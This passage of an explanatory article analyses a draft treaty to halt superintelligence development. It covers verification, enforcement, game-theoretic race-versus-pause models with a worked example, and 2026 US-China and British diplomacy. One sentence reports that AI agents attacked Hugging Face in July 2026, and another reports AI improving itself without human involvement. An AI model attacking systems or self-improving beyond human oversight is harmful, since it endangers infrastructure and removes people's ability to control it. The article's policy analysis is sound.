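Research would be much harder to police. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. But a small team with a new training method needs little more than an office, so outsiders couldn't detect it by its power supply as they can a data centre.

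The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council that other powers could join later. Each would also verify the other's conduct independently, since neither would trust a shared inspectorate with its survival. As worded, Article III would let a council member block an inspection of its own territory, because the council must approve inspections of suspicious sites and its decisions to act require consensus.

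Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use "other means at their disposal" to stop it, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force. Enforcing the treaty might therefore lead to war, though the aim would be to prevent a larger disaster.

Many of these mechanisms have precedents. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits under the START I treaty of 1991. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty. The world has survived those failures, whereas Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could end it.

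### Stages, duration and admitted costs

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign the whole treaty soon. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which require little trust, and adding restrictions as political support grows. Arms control has often developed this way.

The full halt could last for decades. Countries might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems, and once there were strong controls on misuse and a globally supervised development project. In their view, a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody can be confident that it would be long enough.

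Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, surrender the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom. But that reply applies only if somebody can control one, which they consider unlikely.

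The draft allows people to keep running existing models because it assumes these are not yet dangerous enough to restrict. That assumption has become harder to defend. Scher and colleagues warned that if a trained model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive inspections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had already trained. In November, The Straits Times reported, Britain's AI Security Institute found that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". A treaty signed now would probably need the additional controls.

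### The argument from competition

An opponent of a national ban can agree that superintelligence is dangerous. If it is, a rival's system would endanger everybody, so a country that stopped alone would still face the danger. It would also give up the medicines, growth and military power that the technology might bring, and leave decisions about safety to a government that might be less careful. If the rival did stop, a country would be even more tempted to build, since it would be sure of getting whatever benefits the technology brought. Building therefore looks better whatever the rival does, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy.

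Even Scher and colleagues, who support a moratorium, estimate that a Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the ban sought in the statement would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which had a plan for reaching superintelligence and more than $53 billion to invest.

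The Trump administration makes the same case. Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* quotes Trump's claim that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a technological lead is America's best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

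The argument from competition is sound if winning is worth the risk of catastrophe and neither side can check that the other has stopped. If either condition fails, a moratorium may be possible.

### A model in which restraint can pay

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between two states, each of which must either race or pause. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. A pause in the model is a temporary halt to make development as safe as possible, so a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, though its chances fall if the rival races. Such a pause is closer to the moratorium in the statement than to Sobel's permanent ban.

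A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and an uncontrolled superintelligence costs both states C. The expected value to a state is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here s is the chance that the state's own superintelligence would be safe, and r is the chance that its rival's would be. Each equals 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

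The model yields two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state prefers to pause if its rival pauses too. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For evenly matched states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these results:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty about reaching superintelligence (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
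|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 (winner takes all) | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it expects the other to, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of "Trust". Above 8.9, both pause without an agreement. Restraint is easier when the prize is smaller or when there is more doubt that anyone can build superintelligence.

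A lead makes the two states' interests diverge. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it will join a pause at almost any C. The laggard will join only if C exceeds 3.1, because it has little hope of winning unless it speeds up while the leader is being careful.

A threshold of 1.6 is low if catastrophe could mean extinction, so the model seems to support a moratorium strongly. That result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues based this figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Those researchers were not estimating the risk of a race between two states. The model also uses one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained, so a slightly riskier strategy is only slightly faster. A government might instead believe that racing is much faster and only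 slightly dangerous. If the speed advantage stayed the same but the risk fell to 2 per cent, the threshold would rise to about 18.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. The states in their model choose once, while real ones could change course as they learned more. The researchers expect adding more countries would make a stable pause less likely. Real leaders answer to voters, donors and parties as well as to the long-term interest of the state.

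The moratorium's proponents argue that governments increasingly take the danger seriously. They cite the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's second term. His administration has since recast the American institute as "pro-innovation", so concern among researchers and the public has not persuaded the US government, whose consent matters most.

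### A worked example

In this illustration with invented numbers, two rival countries can each build superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth 100, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each country. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe, p, is the same whether one or both build. If neither builds, both get 0.

A country that builds while its rival holds back can expect

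100 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 100 − 1,100p

This is negative when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If both countries believe the risk is higher than that, neither gains by breaking an agreement that the other is keeping, so mutual restraint is stable.

If the rival is already building, a country that holds back can expect −1,000p, since it suffers any catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. If it builds too, it can expect 50 × (1 − p) − 1,000p, which is better by 50 × (1 − p). Unless catastrophe is certain, the country therefore does better by building.

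| Outcome | Expected value at 5% risk | Expected value at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each |
| Only one builds | 45 for the builder, −50 for the other | −65 for the builder, −150 for the other |
| Both build | −2.5 each | −107.5 each |

At 5 per cent, both countries would be better off if neither built, but each would gain by cheating, which is the situation the argument from competition describes. At 15 per cent, a country would be worse off if it cheated on a rival that held back, but each might still build because it wrongly suspects the other of cheating.

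How much suspicion of its rival a country can tolerate depends on how high it thinks the risk is. If it puts the risk at 15 per cent, it should still hold back when it thinks there is up to a 60 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building. If it puts the risk at 10 per cent, it can tolerate a chance of only about 18 per cent. As its estimate of the risk falls towards 1 in 11, it must be more certain that its rival is complying, so it has a greater need for inspections.

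Inspections can also make an agreement stable when governments believe the risk is lower than that. Suppose that inspectors catch a country that cheats with probability d, early enough for the other country to start building too. At 5 per cent risk, the expected payoff from cheating is 45 × (1 − d) − 2.5 × d. This is negative if d is above about 95 per cent, so neither country would have a reason to cheat. But if both governments believe the risk is below 1 in 21, even an open race looks better to them than restraint, and inspections cannot make the agreement stable.

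The threshold depends heavily on the invented costs. If a catastrophe cost 10,000 instead of 1,000, mutual restraint would be stable at a risk of about 1 per cent. The assumption that a second builder adds no risk also favours racing. If a second builder raised the risk from 5 to 15 per cent because both sides cut corners, a country would do better to hold back (−50) than to join (−107.5).

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

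Trump seems to put the risk close to zero. In his UN speech of 22 September 2026, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, according to Boston 25 News' *Is it ‘killer robots’ or ‘super intelligence’?*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had just called for "responsible pacing", citing a UN scientific report that found a slight but real chance of catastrophic harm. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Amodei and Altman were heading to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had rejected. Leaders of more than 20 countries had also urged binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China signed their appeal, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*.

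Chinese President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington the next day for a state visit. The two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. Neither promised to limit development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and reports his claim that it leads China by at least a year. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the leading country should be more willing to pause. Trump's refusal therefore suggests that he doubts the danger rather than fears losing the race.

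The channel could still be useful, because a government whose hospitals or power stations came under attack from an AI agent would need to know whether another state had ordered it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The FRONTIER Act would create such reporting rules in America, but Congress has not passed it.

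Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement governs how militaries use AI and leaves companies free to develop it. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

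Those restrictions may make a future treaty harder to verify. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. The draft treaty relies on inspectors being able to trace the output of a small number of manufacturers. A separate Chinese industry would mean more factories to watch, in a country where foreign inspectors would find it harder to work.

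Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

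### China's statements and rules

Xi speaks more cautiously about AI than Trump does, but he has not publicly proposed a halt. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China took the same position.

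Xi has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, according to Liberal.gr's *Ο Σι Τζινπίνγκ θέλει η Κίνα να αποτελέσει «αντίβαρο»*. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, and Xi said that no single country should dominate the technology. These aims make sense for a country in second place, because they would widen access to AI and give China more say over the rules without slowing its own companies.

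China already has binding rules on AI, but they mainly concern deployment. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment before companies offer the public a service that could influence public opinion. They exempt systems that companies develop but do not offer to the public. They also direct officials to give equal weight to development and security, so China has an innovation mandate of its own.

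China's one-party government could impose a moratorium on its companies faster than Congress could. It would have difficulty convincing other countries that it had done so, because China has no free press or independent courts to expose a secret project. Americans would need inspectors in Chinese data centres, and China would demand the same access in return.

Each side also suspects the other's motives for talking about safety. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had sought the AI talks because it feared losing the race. Trump said after the summit that China wanted "to stop our progress". In the worked example, such suspicion can cause a race even between governments that would both prefer to stop.

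### Britain's plan for a Manchester compact

Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to bring the two sides closer. At the UN in September he promised to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). Leaders would sign the result, the Manchester compact, at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK reported that the AI Security Institute was expected to publish proposed technical standards before the December 2026 summit in Miami.

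The form of the compact is still undecided. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico article, reports that the compact would need American and Chinese consent. Burnham was likely to avoid any substantial move in Miami, where Trump is the host, and begin private talks instead. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, had already reported that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The G20 works by consensus, and its declarations do not bind its members, so the United States could block a compact or sign one and ignore it.

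British officials have therefore begun to talk of a "coalition of the willing" that could act without every member. Such a group could agree on how to test models and report incidents, similar to the first stage that Scher and colleagues propose. It could not stop frontier development without the two countries where most of it takes place. The middle powers have some influence over hardware, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips. But the Netherlands is already resisting an American proposal to tighten controls on China's access to chips, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

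On 4 December King Charles III presented AI principles at Buckingham Palace to executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Under the principles, developers and those who deploy their systems would share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation.
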